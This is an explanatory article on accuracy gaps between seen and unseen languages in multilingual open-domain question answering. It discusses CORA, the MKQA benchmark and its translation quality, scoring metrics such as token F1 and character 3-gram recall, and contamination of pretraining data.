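# Seen and Unseen Languages in Multilingual Open-Domain Question Answering: How Large the Accuracy Gaps Are, What Narrows Them and What They Mean for Users

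## Open-domain question answering and what counts as a seen language

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering a factual question without being given a document that contains the answer. For example, a person or a computer system asked "Which is the 50th state of the United States?" can either recall that it is Hawaii or look it up. The task is harder than reading comprehension, where the system is given a passage and only has to find the answer in it.

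Most open-domain question answering systems today run on language models, neural networks that learn to predict words from large amounts of text. These models answer the same question more accurately in some languages than in others. Researchers who study this gap often train a system on questions in several languages, which they call "seen", and then test it on other, "unseen" languages. The split is complicated because modern systems go through several rounds of training, and a language can appear in one round but not another.

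### Answering from memory and answering from documents

In closed-book answering, the model gets only the question and answers from what it retained in training, so it often gets facts wrong if they were rare in the training text. Its answer can also change with the language of the question, as Qi, Mo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

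The alternative, usually called retrieval-augmented generation, is to search a document collection first and answer from the results. Such a system has two main parts, a retriever that finds passages and a generator that writes the answer. CORA, which Asai, Yu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *One Question Answering Model for Many Languages with Cross-lingual Dense Passage Retrieval*, is a clear early example of a multilingual system of this kind.

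They took Wikipedia in 13 languages and cut the articles into segments of 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which gave 43.6 million passages. A neural network then turned each passage into a passage embedding. This is a list of 768 numbers, and one can think of it as the passage's coordinates in a space where texts on the same subject should lie close together. When a question comes in, a companion network turns it into 768 numbers as well. The retriever then multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

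score(q, p) = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q₇₆₈p₇₆₈

Here q is the question's list and p the passage's. The passages with the highest scores go on to the generator.

The two networks have to learn to produce useful coordinates. Each training example consists of a question, a passage that answers it and several passages that don't, and training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(s⁻)) ]

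In this formula, s⁺ is the score of the passage with the answer, and the sum runs over the scores s⁻ of the other passages. The loss falls as s⁺ rises relative to the other scores. The formula doesn't require the question and the passage to share a language, so a Norwegian question can retrieve a Spanish passage, which a search that matches words would rarely do. But if the networks have learned little about a language, they place its questions in the wrong part of the embedding space, and the search returns irrelevant text. Asai and colleagues saw signs of this in Thai and Khmer, whose embeddings lay far from those of the other languages.

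The generator writes the answer one token at a time, basing each token on the question, the retrieved passages and the tokens it has already written. Because it composes the answer instead of copying a span from a passage, it can in principle answer in Thai from English passages.

Qi and colleagues show a complete run of their system on the question about the 50th state, asked in Chinese. The system first searched Chinese Wikipedia and retrieved three passages, on the origins of state names, the highway Route 50 and how states share sovereignty with the federal government. None contained the answer. It then searched in other languages, found an English and a Japanese passage that both gave Hawaii as the 50th state, and answered in Chinese. A closed-book system, which cannot search, would have had to learn the fact in training.

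### Pretraining, fine-tuning and zero-shot transfer

Pretraining is the first and largest round of training, in which a model learns to fill in missing parts of raw text without human labels. The documentation for Hugging Face's *BERT multilingual base model (uncased)*, a copy of a language model that Google released in 2018, describes how a program hides 15% of the words in a passage and the model predicts them from the rest. The models behind chatbots are trained on the same principle, but they predict the next token of a text.

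Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of one particular task, such as questions with their correct answers. It takes far less computation than pretraining. According to Google's release notes for *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), pretraining an English BERT model took four days on 4 to 16 specialised processors, while fine-tuning it on a standard question-answering set took around 30 minutes on one. Reinforcement learning also often comes late in training. The model produces its own answers, a program scores them, and the training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely.

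Zero-shot transfer means performing a task in a language for which the model had no training examples of that task. For example, a model fine-tuned on English questions may then answer German ones. One explanation is that pretraining leaves the model with similar internal representations for sentences that mean the same thing. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured this similarity in small models pretrained from scratch on English plus one other language (French, German or Spanish), after removing documents that mixed the two. The researchers ran 3,000 pairs of translated sentences through the models. In a middle layer of the network, a sentence's nearest neighbour in the other language was its correct translation in 92.5% of cases. All four languages use the Latin alphabet, however, so the figure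 may not hold for English and Thai.

### Three meanings of "seen"

Researchers may call a language seen because it appears in the pretraining text, because it has annotated question-answer data, or because a particular stage of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning used it. In annotated data, people have marked the correct answers to questions in that language, and often the passages that support them. A language can meet any of these conditions without meeting the others.

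Whether a language counts as seen depends on the experiment. Asai and colleagues count Korean as seen because human annotators had marked passages and answers for Korean questions in XOR-TyDi QA, a set of questions by native speakers of seven languages. They put languages used to train only the retriever or only the generator in separate groups. Qi and colleagues count as seen the languages they used in reinforcement learning. They ran that training on two question sets, and Korean is seen in the XOR-TyDi QA experiment but unseen in the one on MKQA, a set of 10,000 English search questions translated into 25 further languages and dialects.

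The MKQA experiment used 1,000 questions in each of eight languages for training and tested the system on those eight languages and five more. The table shows six of the thirteen, all of which were in the pretraining text of the model, Qwen3-8B from the Chinese company Alibaba. The scores are character 3-gram recall, the share of three-character sequences in the accepted answer that also occur in the model's answer. If the accepted answer is "Hawaii" and the model writes "Hawai", three of the four sequences match and the score is 75.

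| Language | Human-annotated data in XOR-TyDi QA | Used in reinforcement learning on MKQA | Closed-book score, before that stage | Score after it, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | no | yes | 46.5 | 78.9 |
| German | no | no | 46.6 | 80.6 |
| Japanese | yes | yes | 18.7 | 39.3 |
| Chinese | no | yes | 21.6 | 35.4 |
| Korean | yes | no | 12.5 | 33.8 |
| Thai | no | no | 22.3 | 48.6 |

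German is unseen here only in the sense that the reinforcement learning stage left it out. Before that stage, the model already answered German questions from memory as well as French ones, so it had clearly learned a good deal of German. The model therefore missed only 1,000 German questions, a tiny amount beside the 36 trillion tokens of pretraining text reported in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). After the reinforcement learning stage, German scored slightly above French and more than twice as high as Chinese, although French and Chinese were both in the training. Thai, also unseen, scored far below German but above Chinese and Japanese.

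Thai can also be absent from pretraining but present in fine-tuning, as it was for CORA's retriever. The retriever started from the multilingual BERT model described above, whose Hugging Face page lists German but not Thai among its languages. Google added Thai only to a later version, in November 2018. Asai and colleagues fine-tuned the retriever on Thai passages but not German ones, collecting the Thai passages automatically by following Wikipedia's links between articles on the same subject in different languages. On MKQA, CORA scored 30.2 in German and 8.5 in Thai on token F1, which measures word overlap with the accepted answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who knew only the retriever's fine-tuning languages would have expected a higher score in Thai. However, two languages are weak evidence, and the generator came from a different pretrained model with its own mix of languages.

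### Why it is hard to know what a model saw in pretraining

Researchers choose the languages for their own fine-tuning, but they may not know how much of each language was in the pretraining data. The Qwen Team reports 119 languages and dialects, up from 29 in the previous generation, but its description of the pretraining data doesn't include the share of any of them. In a corpus of 36 trillion tokens, a language with one token in every ten thousand would have 3.6 billion tokens, and a language with one in a billion would have 36,000, roughly the length of a short book, but both would count towards the 119.

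Other developers are no more forthcoming. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of AI companies by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 and that training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The list of company reports in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that Alibaba was not one of the seven companies that submitted a report, so the index team compiled its own report on Qwen3.

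Developers would struggle to publish exact language shares even if they wanted to, because text in other languages gets into corpora that are supposed to hold only one. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, measured this in six collections used to pretrain "English" models. They ran a language classifier over each line and kept the lines it labelled non-English with a confidence above 0.6. For the largest collection, they classified a 14% sample and projected the rest. Their estimates ranged from about 300,000 non-English tokens in the smallest collection to 406 million in the largest. The non-English share was under 1%, which is within the error rate of good classifiers, so developers can't rely on filtering to remove it.

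The leak is also very uneven. The training data of RoBERTa, an English model from 2019, held about 37.8 million German tokens and 28,700 Thai ones, a ratio of roughly 1,300 to one. Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested how well such models could support part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on) in about 50 languages. The larger version of RoBERTa reached 93.1% in German, against 92.0% for the multilingual BERT. Its accuracy across languages rose with the amount of text in each language in its training data (a rank correlation of 0.67), and similarity to English explained less. They conclude that such models do not perform true zero-shot transfer to other languages. That seems right in their stricter sense of the term, which requires no earlier contact with the language. The looser sense, which requires only that the model has had no training examples of the task in the language,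 still applies, and most question-answering experiments rely on it.

The correlation across languages can't show that the stray text caused the accuracy, and tagging words is much easier than recalling facts. The classifier also makes mistakes. When the two researchers read 200 lines that it had labelled non-English in a collection of stories, 55 were plain English.

*Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) later found leakage on a larger scale in 780 billion tokens of training data for Google's PaLM model. It found that 1.4% of the natural-language examples were bilingual and that the data unintentionally included more than 30 million translation pairs between English and 44 other languages.

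Shao and colleagues pretrained matching models with and without mixed-language documents, which made up about 2% of their web text. Without these documents, translation scores fell from 22.3 to 9.8 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation. Question answering across languages changed little, with exact matches falling from 30.4% to 27.5% on one test and rising from 21.7% to 23.2% on the other. Both tests supply the passage, so they don't directly measure how well a model recalls facts, and each model still had 60 billion tokens of ordinary text in its second language. The result suggests that mixed-language documents add little to question answering when a language is already plentiful in the training data. It doesn't show how much a few thousand stray tokens help when a model has no other text in a language.

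Counts can also make a small language look better covered than it is. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built *FineWeb2*, a web corpus for more than a thousand languages, and noticed suspiciously large amounts of text for some languages with few speakers online. Most of it was English and German under the wrong label. They traced part of the problem to small Wikipedias, which developers often use to train language classifiers and which contain many untranslated copies of English articles. Corpora for larger languages can be cleaner. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) audits single-language training sets and reports stray English in at most 0.1% of lines for the nine main languages it covers, but in 1.54% for Swahili.

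### What the label leaves open

In the table above, the languages left out of training are not consistently the ones with low scores. Script matches the scores more closely, since the two languages in the Latin alphabet score far above the other four both before and after the reinforcement learning. But script is correlated with other factors, including the amount of pretraining text, the size of the language's Wikipedia and the number of well-covered related languages. A low score in an unseen language may therefore come from the missing training, or from something that tends to go with being unseen and would have held the language back anyway. If missing training is the cause, adding a thousand Thai questions should help Thai speakers a lot, and if it isn't, the money is better spent on Thai text or a better retriever. The cleanest way to find out is to train the same system twice, with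 and without a language, and compare the two scores in that language. Comparing German with Thai can't settle the question because the two differ in so many other ways.

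## MKQA: one set of questions in 26 languages

A system may score higher in Arabic than in Korean because the Arabic questions are easier. People in different countries ask about different things, and some of those things are easier to find out. MKQA addresses this by asking the same questions in all 26 languages. Longpre, Lu and Daiber (2020) describe how they built the dataset at Apple, and many experiments on seen and unseen languages have used it since.

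### From search queries to 26 languages

The three researchers sampled 10,000 queries from Natural Questions, a public collection of Google searches. The collection already had answers, but its annotators had looked for each one in a single Wikipedia article and treated the query as unanswerable if the article didn't contain the answer.

Longpre and colleagues therefore collected new answers. For each query, five annotators independently searched the web, wrote down an answer and chose its type, such as a date, a number, yes or no, or an entity (a person, place or thing). Any answer that at least two annotators gave was accepted. If no two agreed, one of the researchers decided. The new answers cut the share of queries without a short answer from 63% to 32%. For example, the annotators of Natural Questions had found no answer to how many teeth a saltwater crocodile has, because the Wikipedia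 article doesn't give the number. MKQA's annotators found it, 66, on another site.

Graders also linked the entities to Wikidata, a free database that gives each entity an identifier and lists its names in many languages, which made most answers easy to translate. For example, the answer to "who produces the most pistachios in the world" is entry Q794, and Wikidata supplies the name "Iran" in Danish and its equivalent in Japanese or Thai. Templates produced the dates, and professional translators filled in the names that Wikidata lacked. Translators who lived where the language is spoken and had passed an English exam then translated the questions. About 16 people worked on each language.

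MKQA covers 14 language family branches but no language native to South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. Three of its 26 versions are Chinese (Simplified, Traditional and Hong Kong).

### What the shared questions gain and lose

In TyDi QA, an earlier benchmark, native speakers of each language wrote their own questions, and the share that the retrieved passages could answer ranged from 22% in Korean to 69% in Arabic. A low Korean score might therefore only mean that the Korean questions were harder. The Korean and Arabic questions in MKQA are about the same facts, so a difference in score has to come from the system, the translation or the scoring.

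The drawback is that every question was originally typed in English. One asks who won the most money on *Wheel of Fortune*, an American game show. Khmer speakers may have little interest in that, and MKQA doesn't measure how well a system answers the questions they do ask. Sets of natively written questions, such as *MultiLoKo* (2025) and *MSQA* (2026), cover different topics. An audit of *MSQA* found direct English evidence for only 43 of 913 non-English questions.

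However, translated questions aren't necessarily easier for a system. *MIA 2022 Shared Task* (Asai, Longpre and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition that used both MKQA and XOR-TyDi QA, whose questions come from native speakers. The system that did best on the native questions scored 44.7 on them in Japanese and 23.1 on MKQA. The organisers suspected two causes. The non-English training data came from XOR-TyDi QA, and MKQA's American-centred questions usually require evidence in another language, while about half of the native ones can be answered from the speaker's own Wikipedia. A gap between two languages on MKQA therefore partly reflects how well a system transfers facts from English sources.

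### How good the translations are

Longpre and colleagues had graders check just over 1% of the questions, about 100 per language. The graders judged whether each translation was acceptable and whether the accepted answer was right for the translated question.

| Language | Acceptable question translations | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| English | (original) | 97.0% |
| Spanish | 99.0% | 92.1% |
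| Thai | 96.0% | 91.1% |
| German | 99.0% | 91.1% |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 92.2% | 89.3% |

With samples this small, each non-English answer rate could be off by five or six points either way. If these rates are accurate, a system with perfect knowledge would lose about eight more points in Chinese than in English because of faults in the data, and a system that knows only 30% of the answers would lose about two more. These faults can therefore explain a small gap between English and Chinese, but not one of 20 points.

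Some of the errors are hard to avoid in any translated set. The German version of *Finding Nemo* has different voice actors, so the question of who voices a character has a different answer in German. The researchers attributed 44% of the bad answers to such cultural differences, 33% to general faults such as ambiguous questions, and 11% each to wrongly transliterated names and poor translation. These shares seem to come from only nine answers, split four, three, one and one.

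Translation errors can matter more in other datasets. *Mind the Gap... or Not* (2025) corrected translation errors in a multilingual set of mathematics problems and improved how the models' answers were extracted, and much of the gap between English and the other languages disappeared. The same may not happen with MKQA. Strong models solve nearly all of the mathematics problems, so most of their remaining errors come from faults in the data.

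### Exact match and token F1

Scoring starts with normalisation, which removes punctuation, articles and extra spaces from both the system's answer and the accepted one. Exact match gives 1 if the two are then identical and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit. If the system's answer has n tokens (here, simply words), the accepted answer has m, and they share c, then:

precision = c / n

recall = c / m

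F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2c / (n + m)

Papers usually multiply the result by 100. Most questions have several acceptable wordings of the answer, so the official scoring program, *mkqa_eval.py*, compares each prediction with the main answer and all its aliases and keeps the best score.

The accepted aliases differ between languages. For the pistachio question, English has six accepted forms (Iran, Republic of Iran, Islamic Republic of Iran, Islamic Rep. Iran, Persia and "ir"), while Danish has one. The table shows how answers that any reader would call correct are scored.

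| Language | Accepted forms | System's answer | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | the six above | Persia | 100 |
| Danish | Iran | Persien | 0 |
| English | the six above | Islamic Republic of Iran | 100 |
| Danish | Iran | Islamiske Republik Iran | 50 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | Irão, República Islâmica do Irão and two variants | Irã | 0 |

The Danish score of 50 comes from one shared word between a three-word answer and a one-word answer, or 2 × 1 / (3 + 1). The Portuguese case is the most worrying. The country's name is normally spelled "Irã" in Brazil and "Irão" in Portugal. MKQA labels its Portuguese as Brazilian, but a system that answers "Irã" scores 0 on this question.

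The name also shows that languages with spelling similar to English have an advantage. A system that ignores the user's language and replies "Iran" gets full marks in Danish, Swedish, Polish, Malay and Vietnamese, and even in Russian, whose list of accepted answers includes the Latin spelling. It gets zero in Korean, Thai and Khmer. In the shared task, Asai and colleagues found a clear correlation across languages between a strong system's score and the share of answers that are the same as in English.

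The accepted English answers can be incomplete too. One question in the competition asked for the temperature at the centre of the Earth, and the accepted answer was 6000 °C. Several systems answered in kelvin or Fahrenheit and scored zero. The accepted answer to each of the 138 yes-or-no questions is "yes" or "no" in every language, so these questions don't test whether a system can write the language.

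### Languages without spaces between words

Token F1 requires text to be split into words. Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Khmer don't put spaces between words, and they account for six of the 26 versions. The accepted Thai answer to the pistachio question is an unbroken string that means "country Iran". If a system answers with only the Thai word for Iran, its score depends on how the scoring program splits the text.

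| Way of cutting the text | Pieces in accepted answer | Pieces in system's answer | Shared | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At spaces | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Into words | 2 | 1 | 1 | 67 |
| Into characters | 13 | 7 | 7 | 70 |

The shared task's organisers split Japanese, Khmer and Chinese answers into words with ready-made tools for each language. These tools make mistakes, and studies that use different tools can report different scores for identical answers.

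The same problem affects the documents that a system searches. *All Languages Matter* (2026) splits Wikipedia into passages of 100 words, but uses 100 characters for Chinese, Japanese and Thai. A Thai passage of that length holds perhaps 20 or 25 words, so a Thai search may give the model much less text to work with.

### The "no answer" option and the average over languages

Of the 10,000 questions, 1,427 have no clear answer and another 1,815 need a long explanation. The official scoring treats both groups as unanswerable, so the correct response to these 3,242 questions is "No Answer".

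A system submits an answer to every question, together with a probability that no answer exists. The program then sets a threshold t. Wherever the probability exceeds t, it replaces the system's answer with "No Answer". It tries many values of t and keeps the one that gives the highest score:

F1(language) = the highest value, over all t, of (1 / 10,000) × Σ sᵢ(t)

Here sᵢ(t) is the token F1 of question i after any replacement. For a replaced answer, it is 100 if the question is unanswerable and 0 otherwise. Longpre and colleagues adopted this procedure from Natural Questions so that results would not depend on how well researchers had tuned the threshold. It slightly inflates every system's score because the program uses the correct answers to pick the threshold, separately for each language.

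The main score is the macro average, the sum of the 26 language scores divided by 26. Danish, spoken by about 0.08% of the world's people, counts as much as English, spoken by 16.46%, and the three versions of Chinese make up almost an eighth of the total. The average can also hide gaps between languages. In *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 38.3 overall on MKQA by character 3-gram recall, but 55.5 on high-resource languages, which have more digital text, and 30.3 on low-resource ones.

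### The first baselines

Longpre and colleagues tested systems that had learned question answering only from English data. They fine-tuned the systems on Natural Questions after removing the 10,000 queries used in MKQA. They tried three ways of applying the systems to other languages.

In zero-shot transfer, the model trains on English questions and passages and is then given, say, a Korean question with an English passage. In translate-test, the model also trains in English, but a translation program turns the Korean question into English before the model sees it. In translate-train, the program translates the English training questions into Korean, so the model trains on Korean questions and later answers them directly. In all three methods, the passages stayed in English, and the program translated the extracted answer into the user's language.

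The researchers gave the models the English passages that came with Natural Questions, so the models did not have to search for them. They compared multilingual BERT with XLM-R, a stronger model from Facebook trained on more text. The table gives the mean F1 over the 26 languages.

| Model | Zero-shot | Translate-test | Translate-train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 37.8 | 41.4 | 44.1 |
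| XLM-R | 45.5 | 42.9 | 46.0 |

Translating the question improved the weaker model's results but worsened those of the stronger one, XLM-R. XLM-R apparently handled foreign-language questions well enough that translation errors outweighed the benefit of translating.

Comparing translate-train with zero-shot transfer also comes close to isolating the effect of a language being unseen in fine-tuning. Adding the languages to fine-tuning raised multilingual BERT's score by 6.3 points and XLM-R's by only 0.5. On just the answerable questions whose answer appears in the passage, multilingual BERT rose from 20.1 to 32.2 and XLM-R from 38.8 to 40.3. Missing fine-tuning data therefore substantially hurt the model with a weak grasp of the languages but had very little effect on the better one. The test is limited because the training questions were machine translations and the models only had to find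 answers in English text.

Systems that had to find the facts themselves did worse. One translated the question into English, searched English Wikipedia and translated the answer back. It scored 45.2 in English and 36.8 on average. Another searched the Wikipedia of the question's language and averaged 34.1 over the 21 languages its search software supported. A closed-book model, mT5, scored 43.8 in English and 35.0 on average.

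### Why the gap looks smaller than it is

A program that replies "No Answer" to every question scores 32.4 in every language, because 32.4% of the questions are unanswerable. All the figures above need to be compared with this baseline. The best English score, 52.3, is about 20 points above it, while the best Korean and Arabic scores, roughly 38, are about six points above it. The Korean gain over the baseline is therefore less than a third of the English gain, although the Korean score itself is nearly three-quarters of the English score.

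The multilingual BERT baseline in Simplified Chinese is the extreme case. Without any translation, it scored 32.43 in Chinese and 51.97 in English. On the answerable questions alone, it scored 0.01 in Chinese and 36.38 in English. At its best threshold for Chinese, the system refused practically every question and still got more than 60% of its English score.

Even the best average, 46.0, is mostly a reward for refusing. XLM-R with translate-train scored 27.6 on answerable questions and 84.5 on unanswerable ones:

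0.6758 × 27.6 + 0.3242 × 84.5 ≈ 18.7 + 27.4 ≈ 46

The 27.6 is the relevant figure for how often people get the facts they asked for. The same system did equally well on both kinds of unanswerable question, those that need a long answer and those that have no answer.

The floor also distorts comparisons between benchmarks. Longpre and colleagues tested one English model on the same 10,000 questions with two sets of reference answers. It scored 69.4 with the original Natural Questions labels and 52.1 with MKQA's. But a program that always refuses to answer would score about 63 on the original labels, so the model's 69.4 is only about 6 points above its floor, while its 52.1 is about 20 points above the floor for MKQA's labels.

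### Measures for models that answer in sentences

Token F1 suits systems that reply with a bare name. General-purpose language models tend to reply in sentences, and "The largest producer of pistachios is Iran" scores 29 against the accepted "Iran", since five of the six words left after removing "the" don't match. Names can also be spelled in more than one way when written in another alphabet. Chirkova, Rau and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems in *Retrieval-augmented generation in multilingual settings* by proposing character 3-gram recall, which matches sequences of three characters instead of whole words.

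Their example is the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya. If the accepted form is "sofya kovalevskaya" and the model writes "sofia kovalevskaia", neither word matches and word recall is 0. The response contains 9 of the accepted form's 13 three-character sequences, so it scores 69.2 on the new measure. On the pistachio question, the Brazilian "Irã" would score 50 for matching one of the two sequences in "Irão".

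The measure ignores anything extra in the response, so "either Iran or Turkey" scores 100. It also works less well with compact scripts. The Chinese and Korean names for Iran have two characters each, so they contain no three-character sequence and a program needs a special rule to score them. In the questions that Chirkova and colleagues used, the median accepted answer is 6 characters long in Chinese and Korean and 11 in English. A six-character word has four three-character sequences, and one wrong character in the middle breaks three of them.

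A model can also know the answer but reply in the wrong language. The correct language rate tracks this failure by measuring the percentage of responses that an automatic classifier identifies as being in the user's language. Chirkova and colleagues applied it only to responses of more than 20 characters, because the classifier makes many mistakes on short ones. Most MKQA answers are shorter than that, so the measure mainly covers models that write whole sentences. *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) instead counts correct answers in the wrong language separately.

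### Why scores from different studies don't line up

Studies that report MKQA results often differ in which questions they use and how they score them. In the CORA experiments, Asai and colleagues left out the questions labeled "no answer", arguing that one can hardly prove that millions of documents in many languages contain no answer. Without those questions, a program gets no points for refusing to answer. CORA's score of 8.5 in Thai therefore can't be compared with the 32.4 that a program gets under the official scoring by refusing every question.

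Other studies need to know which documents contain the answers, which MKQA doesn't record. They use only the 2,827 questions that also appear in KILT, a benchmark that links Natural Questions queries to Wikipedia pages. Chirkova and colleagues use this subset, as does *Quality-Aware Translation Tagging in Multilingual RAG system* (2025), which tests only Korean, Finnish and Chinese. The answers to these questions are in English Wikipedia, which probably makes the questions easier for systems that search it.

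Some researchers have stopped using string matching to grade answers. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) asked whether a model's internal signals of confidence carry over between languages, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judge which of the model's answers were right.

| Study | Questions scored | Language versions | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | all 10,000 | 26 | token F1 with "no answer" option |
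| Asai and colleagues, CORA | about 6,700 | 26 | token F1 |
| Asai and colleagues, shared task | 5,000 | 12 | token F1 |
| Chirkova and colleagues | 2,827 | 13 | character 3-gram recall |
| Kyriakou and colleagues | 5,237 | 6 | share that GPT-4.1 judged correct |

The size of the gap can depend on how answers are scored. Qi and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B answering from memory, and its character 3-gram recall was two and a half times as high in French as in Japanese. Kyriakou and colleagues also tested the model from memory, and GPT-4.1 judged 18% of its French answers and 12% of its Japanese answers correct, a ratio of one and a half. The questions and prompts differed too, but part of the reason is probably that a long wrong answer in French shares many three-letter sequences with the accepted answer by chance. This happens less in Japanese because it has thousands of characters.

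The judge, GPT-4.1, also missed more correct answers in some languages than in others. Kyriakou and colleagues had native speakers check about 47 answers in each language and found that it recognised 86% of the correct answers in English but only 62% in Japanese. The true accuracy in Japanese may therefore be somewhat higher than 12%.

### Ageing answers and leaked questions

MKQA is still in regular use in 2026. The documentation for BGE, a family of retrieval models, includes a script that tests a retriever on MKQA by counting how often the answer appears in the top 20 passages. Kyriakou and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on it, and the model answered 38% of the questions correctly in English and 14% in Japanese. Qi and colleagues train on MKQA, though Longpre and colleagues built it only for evaluation.

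MKQA's answers date from around 2020, and some are now outdated. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, examined 7,830 entries of Natural Questions, the source of MKQA's queries. They classed 10.19% as time-sensitive, meaning that the answer can change, and looked up the current answers on the web. By July 2025, 24.19% of the time-sensitive entries had outdated answers. That is about 2.5% of all the entries, though the true share is probably somewhat lower because the lookup was right only about 90% of the time.

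Expired answers do little harm to comparisons between languages, because they are wrong in all 26 versions. But they lower the scores of models with recent knowledge. Of GPT-4o mini's answers to the time-sensitive questions, 24% were current but counted as wrong. Kyriakou and colleagues avoided the problem by having GPT-4.1 remove time-sensitive questions. After they also removed duplicates, 5,237 remained of the roughly 6,600 questions that have a short answer other than yes or no.

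Leakage, where a model is trained on the test questions, is harder to measure. The questions and their answers have been public for years, and TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists all 10,000 in its catalogue under the label "train". Natural Questions, a common training set, also contains MKQA's queries. Longpre and colleagues removed them before training, and so did Asai and colleagues for CORA, but users of a general-purpose model usually can't find out whether its developer did the same.

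Leakage from Natural Questions would be in English, so it would help English most and make the gap look wider than it is. *Mind the Gap... or Not* raises the same possibility for its mathematics problems, although correcting the data still narrowed the gap there. In MKQA, leakage could also make the gap look narrower. A model that learns from the French version that Iran produces the most pistachios can use that fact to answer the German version, and may then seem to transfer its skill to an unseen language when it has memorised the answer. A fair test of an unseen language therefore needs questions that were absent from training in every language.

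## CORA and the 2022 shared task: languages with and without training data

Annotated question-answer data exists for only a few languages because people have to produce it by hand. Asai and colleagues built CORA in 2021 to answer questions in other languages too. It uses the same retriever and generator for every language, and it creates much of its own training data from Wikipedia. In 2022 a larger group, also led by Asai, ran a competition in which four teams tried to beat CORA in 16 languages.

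CORA is an old design, and newer systems usually give the retrieved passages to a much larger general-purpose model. It's still useful for studying unseen languages because its builders recorded which parts of the system were trained on each language.

### How CORA makes its own training data

CORA first trains on human-annotated examples, in English from Natural Questions and in other languages from TyDi QA and XOR-TyDi QA. The supporting passage is always in English or the question's language, so the retriever can't learn from these examples to match, say, a Korean question with a Spanish passage. A retriever trained only on these examples often returned irrelevant passages in the question's language or a similar one.

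Asai and colleagues therefore trained CORA in rounds, each of which produces examples for the next:

1. The retriever trains on the current examples.
2. The retriever searches the passages in all 13 languages for each training question, and the generator trains to write the correct answer from the results.
3. A program collects candidate passages in more languages. It takes the ones the retriever has just found and, for English questions, adds others by following Wikipedia's language links.
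4. The generator answers the question from each candidate passage alone. If the answer is correct, the passage becomes a positive example, and otherwise a negative one.
5. The new examples join the training data.

The researchers ran two rounds after the initial training and skipped the mining steps in the last one.

Suppose the English question is "Which is the 50th state?" and its passage comes from the English article on Hawaii. The program looks up the Spanish, Thai and Hebrew articles on Hawaii and takes every passage in them as a candidate. It also uses the title of each article as the translated answer. Most of these passages will contain the name without giving the order of statehood, so the generator has to check them. If the generator is poor at Thai, it will label good Thai passages as negative, and the retriever will learn to rank them lower.

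The retriever trains on the loss given in the first section. The negative passages include those that answer other questions in the same training batch. With a single negative passage, the loss is 0.05 if the right passage scores three points higher than the wrong one, 0.69 if they tie and 3.05 if the right one scores three points lower. When a Spanish passage counts as positive for an English question, training moves their embeddings closer together.

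The generator needs different data because it has to write in the user's language. The researchers took English questions with English passages, used the language links to replace the English answer with its name in another language, and added a tag for that language to the question. They did this for 15 languages. After training, the generator answered "who is the actor that plays the good doctor" with "Freddie Highmore" when given the Italian tag, the correct Korean spelling when given the Korean tag, and a Japanese spelling of "Fred Highmore" when given the Japanese tag. The method only works for answers that have a Wikipedia article, so it leaves out dates and short phrases.

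Both methods therefore expose CORA to less of a language than the word "seen" suggests. Its only Danish training data was names in the answers, and the links paired Spanish passages with English questions. Later work extended the use of these links. For example, *Pre-training Cross-lingual Open Domain Question Answering with Large-scale Synthetic Supervision* (Jiang, Drummond and Cohn, 2024) used them to train a single model that both retrieves passages and answers questions.

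### Scores in four groups of languages

Asai and colleagues sorted the 26 languages of MKQA into four groups by what CORA had trained on. The table averages their token F1 scores within each group for CORA and for a translation pipeline that, like the one in the previous section, finds its answers in English Wikipedia.

| What CORA trained on | Languages | CORA | Translation pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
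| Human-annotated passages and answers | English, Arabic, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Russian | 22.0 | 19.0 |
| Mined passages for the retriever | Spanish, Swedish, Hebrew, Thai | 21.8 | 16.0 |
| Swapped names for the generator only | Danish, German, French, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Portuguese | 29.5 | 25.2 |
| None of these | Hungarian, Vietnamese, Malay, Khmer, Norwegian, Turkish, three versions of Chinese | 15.7 | 10.2 |

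CORA scored 7.5 points higher on the seven languages in which it saw only swapped names than on the languages with annotated data, so annotated data does not seem to be what mattered most. The seven are all European languages written in the Latin alphabet, while the annotated group includes Arabic (12.8) and Korean (12.0).

The unseen group's low average comes mostly from Khmer, at 5.8, and the three versions of Chinese, at 5.2 to 6.7. Without these four, the average rises to 23.7, which is higher than the annotated group's. Norwegian scored 29.2 and Malay 27.8, although CORA had no question-answering data in either.

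However, it isn't fair to drop the four hard languages from one group only. They are also the languages in their group that don't use the Latin alphabet. If we keep only Latin-alphabet languages in every group, the averages are 33.7 for English and Finnish, 31.5 for Spanish and Swedish, 29.5 for the names-only group and 23.7 for the unseen group. These scores fall as the training data shrinks. But one of the two languages in the top group is English, and Hungarian, Vietnamese and Turkish are less similar to English than Danish or Dutch is. So the group averages support opposite conclusions depending on which languages we leave out, and we can't use them to tell how much the training data helped.

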